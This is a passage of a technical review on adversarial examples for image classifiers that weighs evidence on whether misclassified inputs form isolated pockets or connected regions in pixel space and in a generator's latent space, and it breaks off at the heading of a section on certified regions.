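# Adversarial regions and isolated adversarial points: do a classifier's failures form connected areas of a generator's latent space?

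## Failure sets, generators and what "connected" means

An adversarial example is an input, usually a slightly altered image, that a classifier gets wrong although a person would label it correctly. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the discovery to two independent groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks by adding a malicious perturbation to the input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

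Many attacks since then return one misclassified image at a time. Some researchers search instead with an image generator, a model that turns a short list of numbers into an image. Each list is a point in the generator's latent space, which has far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. The points that produce misclassified images might be isolated among points that don't, or they might form connected areas that a tester could search and map.

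### A classifier and a generator of digits

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is a convenient example. It holds 70,000 grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a point in a space of 784 coordinates, called pixel space. A digit classifier gives an image ten scores, one per digit, and labels it with the highest-scoring digit. In *ATLAS-AL*, Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) attack LeNet5, a small network that classifies digits with 99% accuracy.

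Their digit generator takes a class and a latent code z, which is a list of 32 numbers. The latent space is the set of all possible codes. The generator is one half of a generative adversarial network (GAN). During training, a second network learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. Other work uses the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is trained alongside an encoder that maps images to codes, so real images can be located in latent space too.

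The codes used to train a GAN are drawn from a fixed probability distribution, called the prior. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, use the usual one, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A tester can feed in a code that is very unlikely under this prior, such as one with a coordinate of 50, but training never covered such codes and the output may be rubbish. Gibson and colleagues therefore search only a box around the prior's mean, extending a set number of standard deviations in every coordinate.

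The class input makes the generator class-conditional. With the class set to 4, it should draw a 4 for any code z, and the code determines features such as slant and stroke thickness. We write this image as G(z, 4). The class input also supplies the true label, the label a careful person would give, which every attack needs.

An attacker who alters pixels stays close to an image whose true label is already known, and assumes the altered image keeps that label. Song and colleagues define this older kind of adversarial example as an image within a small distance of a correctly classified test image, with the same true label but a different prediction. They then drop the distance condition and define an unrestricted adversarial example as any legitimate image that the classifier labels differently from an idealised human labeller, which makes the older kind a special case.

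### The failure set and the margin

The failure set consists of all latent codes whose images the classifier labels differently from the true label. For 4s, it contains every z for which G(z, 4) looks like a 4 to a person and gets some other label. Attackers often want one particular error, say a 4 labelled as a 9, and the margin measures how close a code comes to producing it:

M(z) = (score for 9) − (highest score for any other digit), with both scores taken at the image G(z, 4).

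If the 9 scores 7.5 and the runner-up scores 6.0, the margin is 1.5 and the attack succeeds. If the 4 scores 9.0 and the 9 scores 6.0, the margin is −3.0 and the attack fails. Gibson and colleagues take the margin from an earlier attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner and look for the set of all codes where it is at least zero. In the digit experiment, they drew 650 codes uniformly from the box for each of 20 pairs of source and target digit and found an average of 1.2 successes per pair, or roughly one code in 540. About three quarters of the pairs had no successes.

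Fixing a target label also changes the geometry. Codes that generate a 4 labeled 9 and codes that generate a 4 labeled 7 form disjoint sets, since each image gets only one label. Yet a path between these sets may consist entirely of failures if it crosses from one to the other through codes where 7 and 9 tie and both score above 4. The full failure set for 4s can therefore be connected even when the separate targeted sets are not, so a statement that "failures are connected" needs to specify which set it is about.

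### Numerous, clustered, large, connected

A connected set is one that does not fall into separate parts. Formally, Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, call a set connected if it cannot be covered by two disjoint open sets that each contain some of it. Path-connectedness is more intuitive and requires that a continuous path inside the set join any two of its points. Every path-connected set is connected, but some unusual connected sets are not path-connected. The two conditions are equivalent for open sets, which contain a small ball around each of their points. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, define connectedness by paths.

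A connected component of a set is a connected piece that isn't part of a larger one. If the bad 4s form two components, any gradual change of the code from one group to the other passes through a 4 that the classifier gets right.

Whether two points are connected can depend on where the path between them is allowed to go. Beise and colleagues construct a small network to show that a decision region, the set of all inputs that get one label, can split into disconnected pieces when inputs are restricted to a square. Two components that are separate inside the box in the digit experiment could likewise be joined outside it.

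Three weaker claims are often made alongside connectedness. One is that failures are numerous, meaning that a search finds many of them. Their number says little about how they are arranged. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) adjusted the random noise from which an image generator starts until a detector of AI-generated images erred. It then plotted the codes that caused errors among the original random ones, and the two were interspersed, with no distinct cluster. The plot reduces 16,384 dimensions to three by t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together but distorts much else. It is therefore weak evidence about the true arrangement, but it illustrates how failures could be numerous without clustering.

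Another meaning of "connected" is that failures cluster, so they are denser in some parts of latent space than in others. In *Defuse*, Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021) define a "misclassification region" in this way, as a ball in a VAE's latent space where the share of failures exceeds a threshold. They judged it too strict to expect an error on every image in the ball. With a threshold of 60%, up to 40% of the codes in the ball may cause no error, and the failures could form one piece with holes in it or many separate fragments. Speth, Jasper and colleagues, in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks Using Gradient-Based Search*, likewise treat clusters of failing codes as regions of potential defects. Grouping failures into a cluster does not establish that an unbroken path of failures runs between two of its members.

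Failures may also fill a volume, so that a randomly drawn code has a real chance of being a failure. But in 32 dimensions, halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by more than four billion, so a region can stretch across much of the latent space and still contain almost none of its volume.

How one draws the codes also matters. Codes from a 32-dimensional normal prior lie about 5.7 from the centre. Codes drawn uniformly from a box extending three standard deviations each way lie about 9.8 from it, a distance the prior almost never produces. A rate such as one in 540 is therefore a share of the box, and the rate among the codes a generator ordinarily uses could be quite different.

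None of these three properties determines whether a failure set is connected. Two separate large balls filled with failures are clustered and have a large volume, but they form two components. A thin thread through latent space is a single component, even though it has almost no volume and no dense centre.

### Why no failure is a lone point

In the idealised setting with real-valued pixels, continuity rules out isolated adversarial points in latent space. A small change in the code z makes a small change in the image, which makes a small change in the scores, so the margin M is a continuous function of z. The set on which a continuous function is positive is open, a standard result that Nguyen and colleagues apply to decision regions. Every successful code therefore has a ball of successful codes around it.

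The size of the ball follows from a bound on how fast the margin can change. Suppose that for some number L and any two codes z and z′,

|M(z) − M(z′)| ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖,

where ‖z − z′‖ is the distance between them. L is then a Lipschitz constant of the margin. Take a code with margin a greater than 0. The margin at z′ is at least a − L · ‖z − z′‖, which stays positive as long as z′ is closer to z than a/L. So the attack succeeds throughout a ball of radius a/L.

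Brau and colleagues explain where such an L comes from. When one function feeds into another, their Lipschitz constants multiply. If the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most H, and the classifier stretches them by at most K when mapping images to scores, then L can be √2 · K · H. The factor of √2 is there because the margin is a difference of two scores.

As an illustration with invented numbers, a = 1.5, K = 10 and H = 5 give an L of about 71 and a radius of about 0.02, whereas two random codes from the 32-dimensional prior lie about 8 apart. This radius is only a lower bound. Brau and colleagues note that multiplying constants layer by layer typically overestimates L, so the real ball may be much larger.

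Defenders normally use this inequality to certify that no small perturbation can change a prediction. Brau and colleagues stress that the certificate does not show the prediction is correct. A model that is confidently wrong at one point is therefore wrong throughout a neighbourhood of that point.

An "isolated" failure must therefore be a component that is very small, very thin in some directions, or cut off from the other failures, since it cannot be a single point. Continuity allows all three. It does limit how many components can reach a given margin inside a bounded box, because each needs room for its own ball, but in 32 dimensions an extremely large number would fit.

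Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that, on a real computer, rounding can shift a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant describes the network as it actually runs. On three image classifiers, Murray found points where rounding invalidated a robustness certificate, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic.

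At the radii people normally certify, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary digital images found no such case in the naturally trained models. It found some only after Murray deliberately altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. For an ordinary digit classifier, the argument seems to hold at any scale that matters to a tester. Stored images also have only 256 grey levels per pixel, so each image is strictly an isolated point. Describing a set of images as connected therefore assumes that pixels can take any value between those levels.

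### What the argument assumes about the true label

The codes in the ball of radius a/L produce images that the classifier labels 9, but they are failures only if the images are still 4s. Near some codes, the 4 gradually turns into a 9, and the classifier's label becomes correct. The guaranteed radius for failures is therefore the smaller of a/L and the distance to the nearest code whose image a person would no longer call a 4. That distance should be well above zero for a clear 4, but for an ambiguous scrawl it may be zero, or there may be no true label.

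The generator can also produce an image of the wrong class. Song and colleagues measured how often this happens by paying five crowd workers to label each image and taking the majority label. For real MNIST digits, the majority label matched the official one 99.6% of the time.

They then used their generator to make 1,000 misclassified images of each digit for each of two classifiers with certified defences against small perturbations. The workers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. More than one in ten images were therefore not failures by the human standard. For the digit 1, the workers confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3%.

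The search selects codes at which the classifier's label differs from the class given to the generator. If the generator is given class 1 but draws a 7, and the classifier correctly labels the image 7, the search still counts that code as a classifier failure. Some of the codes in a region of positive margin may therefore be generator errors, and someone has to look at the images to identify them.

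Holding the true label fixed can make failures harder to find. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports only limited success with latent-space attacks meant to change a model's prediction without changing the true label. Pixel-space attacks on an ordinarily trained model, by contrast, could succeed on almost any sample.

### Connected codes and connected images

A continuous generator maps a connected set of codes to a connected set of images; Nguyen and colleagues state the general fact for continuous functions. A path through failing codes therefore produces images that change gradually and all fail. The reverse can fail in two ways, so a connected set of images may come from a disconnected set of codes.

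The generator may map different latent codes to the same image, so a connected set of failing images can come from disconnected sets of codes. For example, suppose a toy generator takes a single latent number z and draws a stroke of thickness z², and a classifier fails whenever the thickness is between 1 and 4. The failing images form one unbroken range, but the failing codes form two, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, because the codes between them produce strokes too thin to cause an error.

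The connection may also run through images that the generator cannot make. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a function that maps each number x to the point (−x³, x³), so its outputs fill only a diagonal line in the plane. A connected, horseshoe-shaped set can cross that line in two places, and the numbers that land in it then form two separate pieces. Similarly, the images that a digit generator can draw by using 32 numbers to control 784 pixels form a thin sheet in pixel space, and two groups of bad 4s on the sheet may be connected only through smudges that lie off it.

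Evidence from pixel space is therefore a poor guide to latent space. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) observe in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* that images with similar predictions are generally connected in pixel space, and that for trained models the connecting paths are close to straight lines. The latent codes that generate those images may or may not be connected. Shapes can also differ between the two spaces. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) describes how a boundary that is flat in latent space can be highly curved in pixel space.

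Separation carries over from images to codes. If two failing images lie in different connected components of the set of failing images, no path of failing codes can join the codes that produced them, because the generator would turn that path into a path of failing images. The class input also separates codes. Codes for 4s and codes for 9s lie in two separate copies of the latent space, so no path joins them, even when a sloppy 4 and a sloppy 9 look almost the same.

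The literature contains four views of how a classifier's failures are arranged. Some researchers take adversarial examples to be isolated pockets surrounded by inputs that the classifier gets right, while others hold that they fill large regions of pixel space. A third group places the regions in latent space, where a tester could find and map them, and sceptics reply that such regions only reflect the generator. Researchers disagree about whether failures are connected, what evidence could establish this, and whether a tester can learn anything from a region that a long list of single attacks would not show.

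## The view that adversarial examples are isolated pockets

The paper that introduced the term "adversarial example" also gave the first account of how such images are arranged. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a wrong label of their choice. For an image x and a label l, they wanted the shortest change r such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum:

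c · (size of r) + (the network's loss for label l at x + r).

The loss is low when the network gives l a high probability. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that follows the slope of a function, and searched over the weight c to keep the change small.

The search found an adversarial example for every image tested, on every network. On AlexNet, a photograph classifier, the typical change per pixel was 0.0065, or less than two of the 256 levels in a stored image. Random noise did far less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits barely readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

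Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how a network with a test error below 2% could misclassify an image very close to every test image. They suggested that adversarial images lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, so a test set would almost never contain one. These images might still be dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies near virtually every test case. They offered this as a possible explanation and said they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial images occur.

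### What the rational numbers would imply

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into an explicit classifier. It labels numbers as positive or negative, and gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier almost surely labels it correctly. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so an attacker can always cause an error with an arbitrarily small change.

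If failures were distributed like the rational numbers on the number line, they would be completely disconnected. An irrational number lies between any two rationals, so every path from one failure to another would pass through correct answers. This would be a problem for anyone searching with a generator, because disconnected sets of failing images come from disconnected sets of latent codes.

In two or more dimensions, however, a set can be improbable and dense but still be connected. For example, the points in the plane with at least one rational coordinate form an infinitely fine grid of horizontal and vertical lines. The grid has zero area and comes arbitrarily close to every point, but it is a single component because any two of its points are joined by a path along the lines. Szegedy and colleagues had observed that failures are rare in test sets and close to every image, and both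 observations are as consistent with a connected set as with isolated points.

Neither picture can be literally true of a network with continuous scores. Continuity means that every clear failure is surrounded by other failures, but also that every image the network gets right by a positive lead is surrounded by a ball of correct answers. That ball contains no failures, so failures cannot be dense. Szegedy and colleagues themselves bounded how far each of AlexNet's eight layers can stretch distances. The product of their bounds is about 790,000, which is very large but finite, while the rational-number classifier has no finite bound. "Dense" can therefore only mean that nearly every image has a failure within some small distance.

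One large region can also produce that pattern. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews theorems about spaces in which most points lie close to any set of appreciable size. As the dimension grows, the average change needed to move most correctly classified inputs into an error region can shrink toward zero.

In an invented example, points come from a standard normal distribution in 150,528 dimensions, the number of values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, and a classifier errs wherever the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. The errors make up 1% of all draws and form a single connected region with a flat boundary. Half of all draws lie within 2.33 of that boundary, a distance equivalent to a root-mean-square change of only 0.006 standard deviations per coordinate.

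The contrast with random noise has a similar explanation. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that linear classifiers, which have flat boundaries, tolerate √d times as much random noise as adversarial noise, where d is the input dimension. For MNIST digits this factor is 28, so noise of standard deviation 1 should leave many digits correctly labelled even if a flat boundary is only 0.06 away.

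Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that the chance of random noise crossing a nearby flat boundary falls exponentially as the dimension grows. They also compared random noise with adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For networks that separate two of the classes, an attack typically succeeded on 90% of test images. They then gave each vulnerable image 2,000 random changes, up to twice as large as the successful attack. At least one of these changes caused an error in only 0.17% of the vulnerable images. Failures that random noise rarely finds therefore don't have to be isolated pockets.

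Tanay and Griffin also asked how training would create pockets everywhere. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed to the networks' strong non-linearity. A year later, two of them changed their minds, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the networks' linearity instead. Tanay and Griffin disagreed with that explanation as well. They proposed that real images occupy a thin sheet in pixel space and that the boundary between two classes can run very close to it, which doesn't require pockets.

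### Fractured boundaries

More recent experiments support the pocket view. Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, argue that a network's classification boundary is highly fractured. On their account, the boundary runs around every clean image, and each image has small "cracks" of adversarial examples near it.

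They trained ten copies of the digit classifier LeNet that differed only in their random starting weights. Then they attacked the first copy, starting from a test image of a 1, until each attack had produced at least 80 to 100 images with the same wrong label. For each altered pixel, they recorded the range of values across those images. They let only the pixels with the widest ranges vary and left the others at their original values. These ranges define a box in pixel space, from which they drew 1,000 new images.

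| Attack and wrong label | Pixels varied | Errors by the attacked copy | Errors by the other nine copies | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonFool, 2 | 60 | 0% | 0–100% | 4.9–5.7 |
| Pointwise, 8 | 35 | 81% | 48–97% | 5.2–14.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 6 | 150 | 0% | 0–100% | 7.3–8.4 |
| Basic iterative, 7 | 380 | 78% | 0% | 8.2–9.1 |
| Fast gradient sign, 2 | 375 | 92% | 0% | 14.3–14.4 |
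| Moment iterative, 0 | 230 | 99.6% | 0–100% | 21.3–22.6 |

Two of the boxes fooled the attacked copy most of the time but never fooled the other nine copies. A photograph of an aeroplane gave a similar result with five copies of a larger network, MobileNet. Once the box varied about 200 of the 3,072 pixel values, the attacked copy misclassified every sample, while another copy classified them all correctly. The position of some failures therefore seems to depend on chance differences between training runs, as one would expect if those failures were isolated pockets.

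Shu and colleagues conjecture from this that all the adversarial regions together have zero probability, because each has fewer dimensions than pixel space, as a line has fewer than a plane. Two networks that differ only on such regions have the same expected test error, so a network could have errors beside every image and still get a perfect test score. Shu and colleagues also conjecture that the network's function is discontinuous at the edges of these regions and perhaps inside some of them.

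The experiment does not establish either one. The boxes have fewer dimensions than pixel space because Shu and colleagues held the remaining pixels fixed. Since the classifier's scores are continuous, a clearly misclassified image in a box stays misclassified when those pixels also change slightly, so the real region has full dimension and some volume. The label jumps at the edge of a region, but this happens at the boundary of every classifier, even though the scores are continuous.

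These regions could still have zero probability if natural images never fall in them, but researchers disagree about whether that is the case. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an MNIST experiment in which targeted adversarial images were identifiable by their low estimated density. It also cites work proposing that adversarial examples can exist where density is high.

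The evidence that cracks lie close to every image is also weaker than the table might suggest. For this digit, Shu and colleagues set the radius of the neighbourhood at 6. Only the NewtonFool box lies wholly inside it, and the attacked copy labelled all 1,000 samples from that box correctly. Part of the pointwise box also lies inside. The other boxes are farther away, and the high error rates in three of them suggest areas of some extent rather than scattered points. Shu and colleagues did not test whether any two boxes join. They note that they can find only regions that existing attacks lead them to, and only in low-resolution images.

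### A vote over a small cube

Work on a defence against adversarial examples gave better evidence that the areas are thin. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) took a test image of a 0 and made adversarial versions for each of the nine wrong labels. They then drew 10,000 random points from a small cube in pixel space around each version. For most of the adversarial images, the network correctly labelled a majority of the surrounding points 0.

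Their defence, region-based classification, draws 1,000 points from the cube around an input, classifies each and predicts the most common label. Cao and Gong set the cube's size by enlarging it until accuracy on clean images began to drop. At the chosen size, each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images stayed at 99.4% and 90.1%, respectively.

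Carlini and Wagner's attack, the strongest small-change attack of the time, had always succeeded against the undefended networks when aimed at a chosen label. Against the vote, it succeeded on 0.2% of attempts on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. When any wrong label counted, those rates rose to 19% and 16%. Attacks that make large changes to a few pixels did better, and one of them reached 98% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10 when any wrong label counted.

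The defence would not work this well if the boundary were flat. When an attack stops just past a flat boundary, slightly more than half of a symmetrical cube around the adversarial image lies on the wrong side, so the wrong label wins the vote. MNIST is a poor test of this because black pixels can only get lighter, which makes the cube lopsided. The asymmetry matters less on CIFAR-10, where the vote restored the right label in 84% of cases. Around most of those images, the correct area must therefore curve around the wrong one.

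In so many dimensions, though, a slight curve in the region's boundary is enough to leave most of the cube outside the region. Suppose that the wrong label filled a ball of radius 9 in CIFAR-10's pixel space and that the attack stopped just inside its surface. A random point of the cube lies about 0.64 from the adversarial image, almost entirely in directions tangent to the surface, and moving in those directions leads out of the ball. About 98% of the cube would therefore fall outside, and the vote would be almost unanimous even though the region is far from thin, with a radius 14 times that distance.

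Later attacks found adversarial examples deeper inside the wrong label's region. Cao and Gong themselves tried a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that makes the classifier score the wrong label well above the others. It beat the vote every time, but the changes were about 70% larger on MNIST and twice as large on CIFAR-10, and many of the altered digits no longer looked like the originals.

*Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) introduced OptMargin, an attack designed to defeat the vote in region-based classification. It looks for one small change that fools the network at the altered image and at 19 points around it, each shifted in a different random direction. The attack reduced the accuracy of region-based classification to 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. Its changes were about twice as large as the ordinary attack's on MNIST, where the original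 digit was still clearly visible, and 37% larger on CIFAR-10.

So the ordinary attack had stopped at the edge of a wrong area wide enough to change the result of the vote. But He and colleagues found that it took less random noise to change the label of the new adversarial images than of clean ones. A classifier trained on the distances to the surrounding boundaries distinguished the two with 90.4% accuracy. The wrong areas around these adversarial images seem to be narrower than the correct areas around clean ones, though much wider than the first results implied.

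### Evidence for small or thin pieces

The weaker form of the view is that failures make up a great many tiny or thread-like components. Several observations would favour it:

- Failures give way to correct answers after a short distance in most directions, even when an attack searches for room.
- Paths between two failures keep running into correct answers, even when they are free to bend.
- The number of separate pieces keeps growing as the search becomes finer.

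On the first point, OptMargin found adversarial regions about the size of the cube for most images. Szegedy and colleagues' own results also fit poorly with small pockets. When they lengthened their adversarial changes to MNIST digits by about 40%, the attacked networks still misclassified every image. If the pockets were small and round, some images would have come out on the far side, although long threads in the direction of the attack would still have contained them. For one network, the share of adversarial images that also fooled a network trained on different digits rose from 5.9% to 43%. Lengthening the changes should not have helped so much if the accidents of one training run determined where the pockets lie.

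*Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to count the regions into which a classifier divides its input space. The method draws a straight line between two random training images and counts the stretches on which the predicted label stays the same. A ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10 averaged about 3.3 stretches per line. Nine in ten random pairs belong to different classes and need at least two stretches, so the typical line has only one or two more than the minimum. This is far fewer than a finely divided space would produce, but sampling points along the line could miss very thin regions. The count also includes regions where the label is correct, and, as Li and colleagues point out, regions that look separate on a slice may connect in the full space.

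This weaker form still has defenders. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites theory and experiments suggesting that low-dimensional regions of small volume account for the prevalence of adversarial examples. It therefore argues for requiring a network to withstand most small changes instead of every one. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the corresponding measurement, the proportion of a small ball around an input that is adversarial. A tiny proportion would support the claim about volume, but it would be little evidence of isolation, because the edge of one large region can enter many such balls and fill very little of each.

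## The view that adversarial examples fill large regions of pixel space

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a neural network behaves almost like a linear function of its input pixels, and that a linear function fails over broad areas. They therefore rejected the comparison of adversarial examples to rational numbers.

### The linear case

Suppose a linear classifier separates 4s from 9s in images of 784 pixels. Its margin for the label 9 is M(x) = w · x + b, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant b. The weights have an average size of 0.05, and a clear 4 has a margin of −3.0. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.1, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. This raises the margin by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92 to +0.92, so the classifier labels the image 9.

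In general, the margin grows by ε · m · n, where ε is the change per pixel, m the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. With more pixels, an attacker can move the margin further without changing any pixel more. With random signs and weights of equal size, the margin typically moves by only 0.14. This is 28 times less, the same factor that separated random from adversarial noise on MNIST.

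For a network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest at the image. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε per pixel. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of test digits and a deeper network misclassify 89.4%. An attack that assumes linearity would rarely succeed if failures occurred only at very precise locations.

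In the worked example, any change r succeeds if w · r is more than 3.0, so the exact change hardly matters. With equal weights, the boundary is 2.14 away in Euclidean distance, and a change of length 5 succeeds whenever it points within about 65 degrees of w. Because the boundary is flat, the images labelled 9 within distance 5 of the original fill a cap of a ball. The straight line between any two points of the cap stays inside it. If a person would still see a 4 throughout the cap, the failures around this image form one connected region.

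The cap fills about one part in 10³⁶ of the ball. This is consistent with the argument in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) that adversarial images must occupy a very small volume, because otherwise a few samples of random noise would produce one. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) models adversarial regions close to an image as such caps.

The linear account also predicts that an attacker who can use only some directions needs a larger change. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) shows that a random k-dimensional slice of a d-dimensional space typically contains a fraction √(k/d) of the gradient's length. For 32 dimensions out of 784, this is about 0.2, so an attack confined to the slice needs a change about five times as long. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) found that the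 success of attacks in random slices closely followed the linear prediction in all its experiments. The images a digit generator can produce form a thin, curved sheet that is far from random, so the factor of five is only a rough guide to searches in latent space.

Goodfellow and colleagues examined the extent of the failures directly by moving an image of a 4 along the gradient-sign direction. The scores changed almost linearly with ε, and wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε. However, this was a single line through pixel space, and far along it the digit became unrecognizable. They say that most of pixel space consists of adversarial examples and such "rubbish" images, but rubbish images have no true label and therefore cannot belong to a failure set.

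### Random noise around adversarial images

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, used noise to test how far a failure extends around an adversarial image. They studied a linear classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images by searching for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label. The photographs came from five classes, with five images per class and five wrong labels per image.

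They then added random noise to each adversarial image and to its original, and recorded how often the label stayed the same across 100 noisy copies per test. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the attack's pixel changes, so the noise was typically about 0.18 to 5.7 times as large as those changes.

Leaving the adversarial areas completely took much stronger noise than the original distortion, especially for OverFeat. Tabacof and Valle concluded that adversarial images are not isolated. The correctly classified originals were much more stable than the adversarial images. Results varied widely between images. For OverFeat, usually either all 100 copies of an image kept the label or all of them lost it.

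A flat boundary would produce much of this pattern. Suppose an attack overshoots the boundary by 1% of its length, and the noise is as strong as the attack. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move an image back across it. For OverFeat's 146,523 pixel values, the overshoot is 3.8 standard deviations of that part, so 99.99% of noisy copies stay adversarial. For MNIST's 784 pixels, it is 0.28 standard deviations, and 61% stay adversarial. The original image is almost 100 times as far from the boundary as the adversarial one, so the original is far more stable in both cases. The greater stability on photographs may therefore come from the larger number of pixels rather than from wider adversarial regions.

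With two labels and a flat boundary, about half the copies would stay adversarial however strong the noise. The images eventually left the adversarial region, which suggests that the boundaries curve or that the noise moves images into regions with other labels. At high noise levels, more images did stay adversarial for the linear MNIST classifier than for the convolutional network.

Random probing alone gives little evidence about connectedness. Tabacof and Valle did not classify the images between one noisy copy and another, so two copies with the same wrong label could lie in separate components. Probing can also miss a connection when two areas join through a passage so narrow that random noise never lands in it. If nearly all copies fail at every noise level, one large region is the natural explanation, but a test of connectedness has to check the points along a path.

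### Counting independent directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many independent directions lead from an image to a failure. They looked for changes to the image at right angles to one another, each of which had length at most 5 and fooled the same network.

Tramèr and colleagues start from the linear approximation. If a change of the permitted length succeeds whenever the cosine of its angle to the gradient is at least α, then at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular changes can succeed. This is because the squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and each successful direction contributes at least α². An attacker can reach the limit, rounded down to a whole number, by arranging the directions evenly around the gradient, like the legs of a tripod around its axis.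 In the worked example, α is 2.14/5, or 0.43, so the limit is five directions. For real networks α was unknown, so they tried several values and kept the set of directions with the most successes.

On MNIST, they found an average of 44.28 directions for a fully connected network, and 24.87 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24. They also drew random changes from the space that the directions span. These fooled the first fully connected network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%; for the convolutional pair, the rates were 80% and 63%.

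In a linear model with two labels, half of the directions in such a space lead away from the boundary. A rate of 99% therefore means either the samples were mixtures with positive weights or the network also failed on the opposite side.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the sharing to how close the two networks' boundaries are. In a related experiment, an undefended network's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and a second undefended network's boundary differed by only 0.32. A change of length 5 is long enough to cross both. This fits poorly with the idea that chance differences between training runs determine where failures lie. However, the convolutional networks shared only about one direction in seven, and Shu and colleagues found boxes of failures that never fooled the other copies of the same network. Many networks seem to share part of the adversarial area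 around an image, while the rest is specific to individual networks.

The networks are also less linear than the argument assumes. A network with standard ReLU units consists of many linear pieces joined together. When Tramèr and colleagues searched only the piece containing the original image, they found an average of 2.58 directions for the shallower fully connected network. For the deeper one, they found no failure within distance 5 for any image tested, although the gradient-sign attack always succeeded. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the gradient-sign direction crosses more linear pieces than a random direction does, and concluded that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. The finding does rule out a single linear piece containing both the image and its adversarial version, but a broad region could still stretch across many pieces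 if the margin keeps rising from one to the next.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found a more serious problem with the count. Tramèr and colleagues clipped altered pixels to the permitted range, which alters the direction of a change. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped changes was still at right angles, so 44 is not a reliable estimate of the dimension. It also looks high compared with a linear model, in which at most nine perpendicular changes of length 5 can reach a boundary 1.64 away.

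Paiton and colleagues built the pixel limits into the search. Their method searches for the shortest change that causes any wrong label, then looks for another at right angles to all the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, they stopped after finding 50 such directions for each of 100 test images. Changes of length 0.5 along each of the first ten directions were enough to fool an ordinarily trained network on every image. A network trained on adversarial examples still classified most of the images correctly at that length.

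Paiton and colleagues then chose 100 random directions within each set of axes and searched for the boundary along each one. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions, which they take as evidence against isolated adversarial examples. The measurements include only directions in which the boundary lay within the pixel limits. For the ordinary network, this was at least 40% of the directions. The measurements show the distance at which the label changes, but they don't show how far the wrong area extends beyond that point or whether the areas behind different crossings join.

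The results for MNIST were weaker. For more than 95% of the images, the search found fewer than 30 directions, and most of the adversarial images lay in thin regions between the decision boundary and the limits of the pixel range. Broad regions on CIFAR-10 therefore do not guarantee broad regions on MNIST.

### Certified regions of failures

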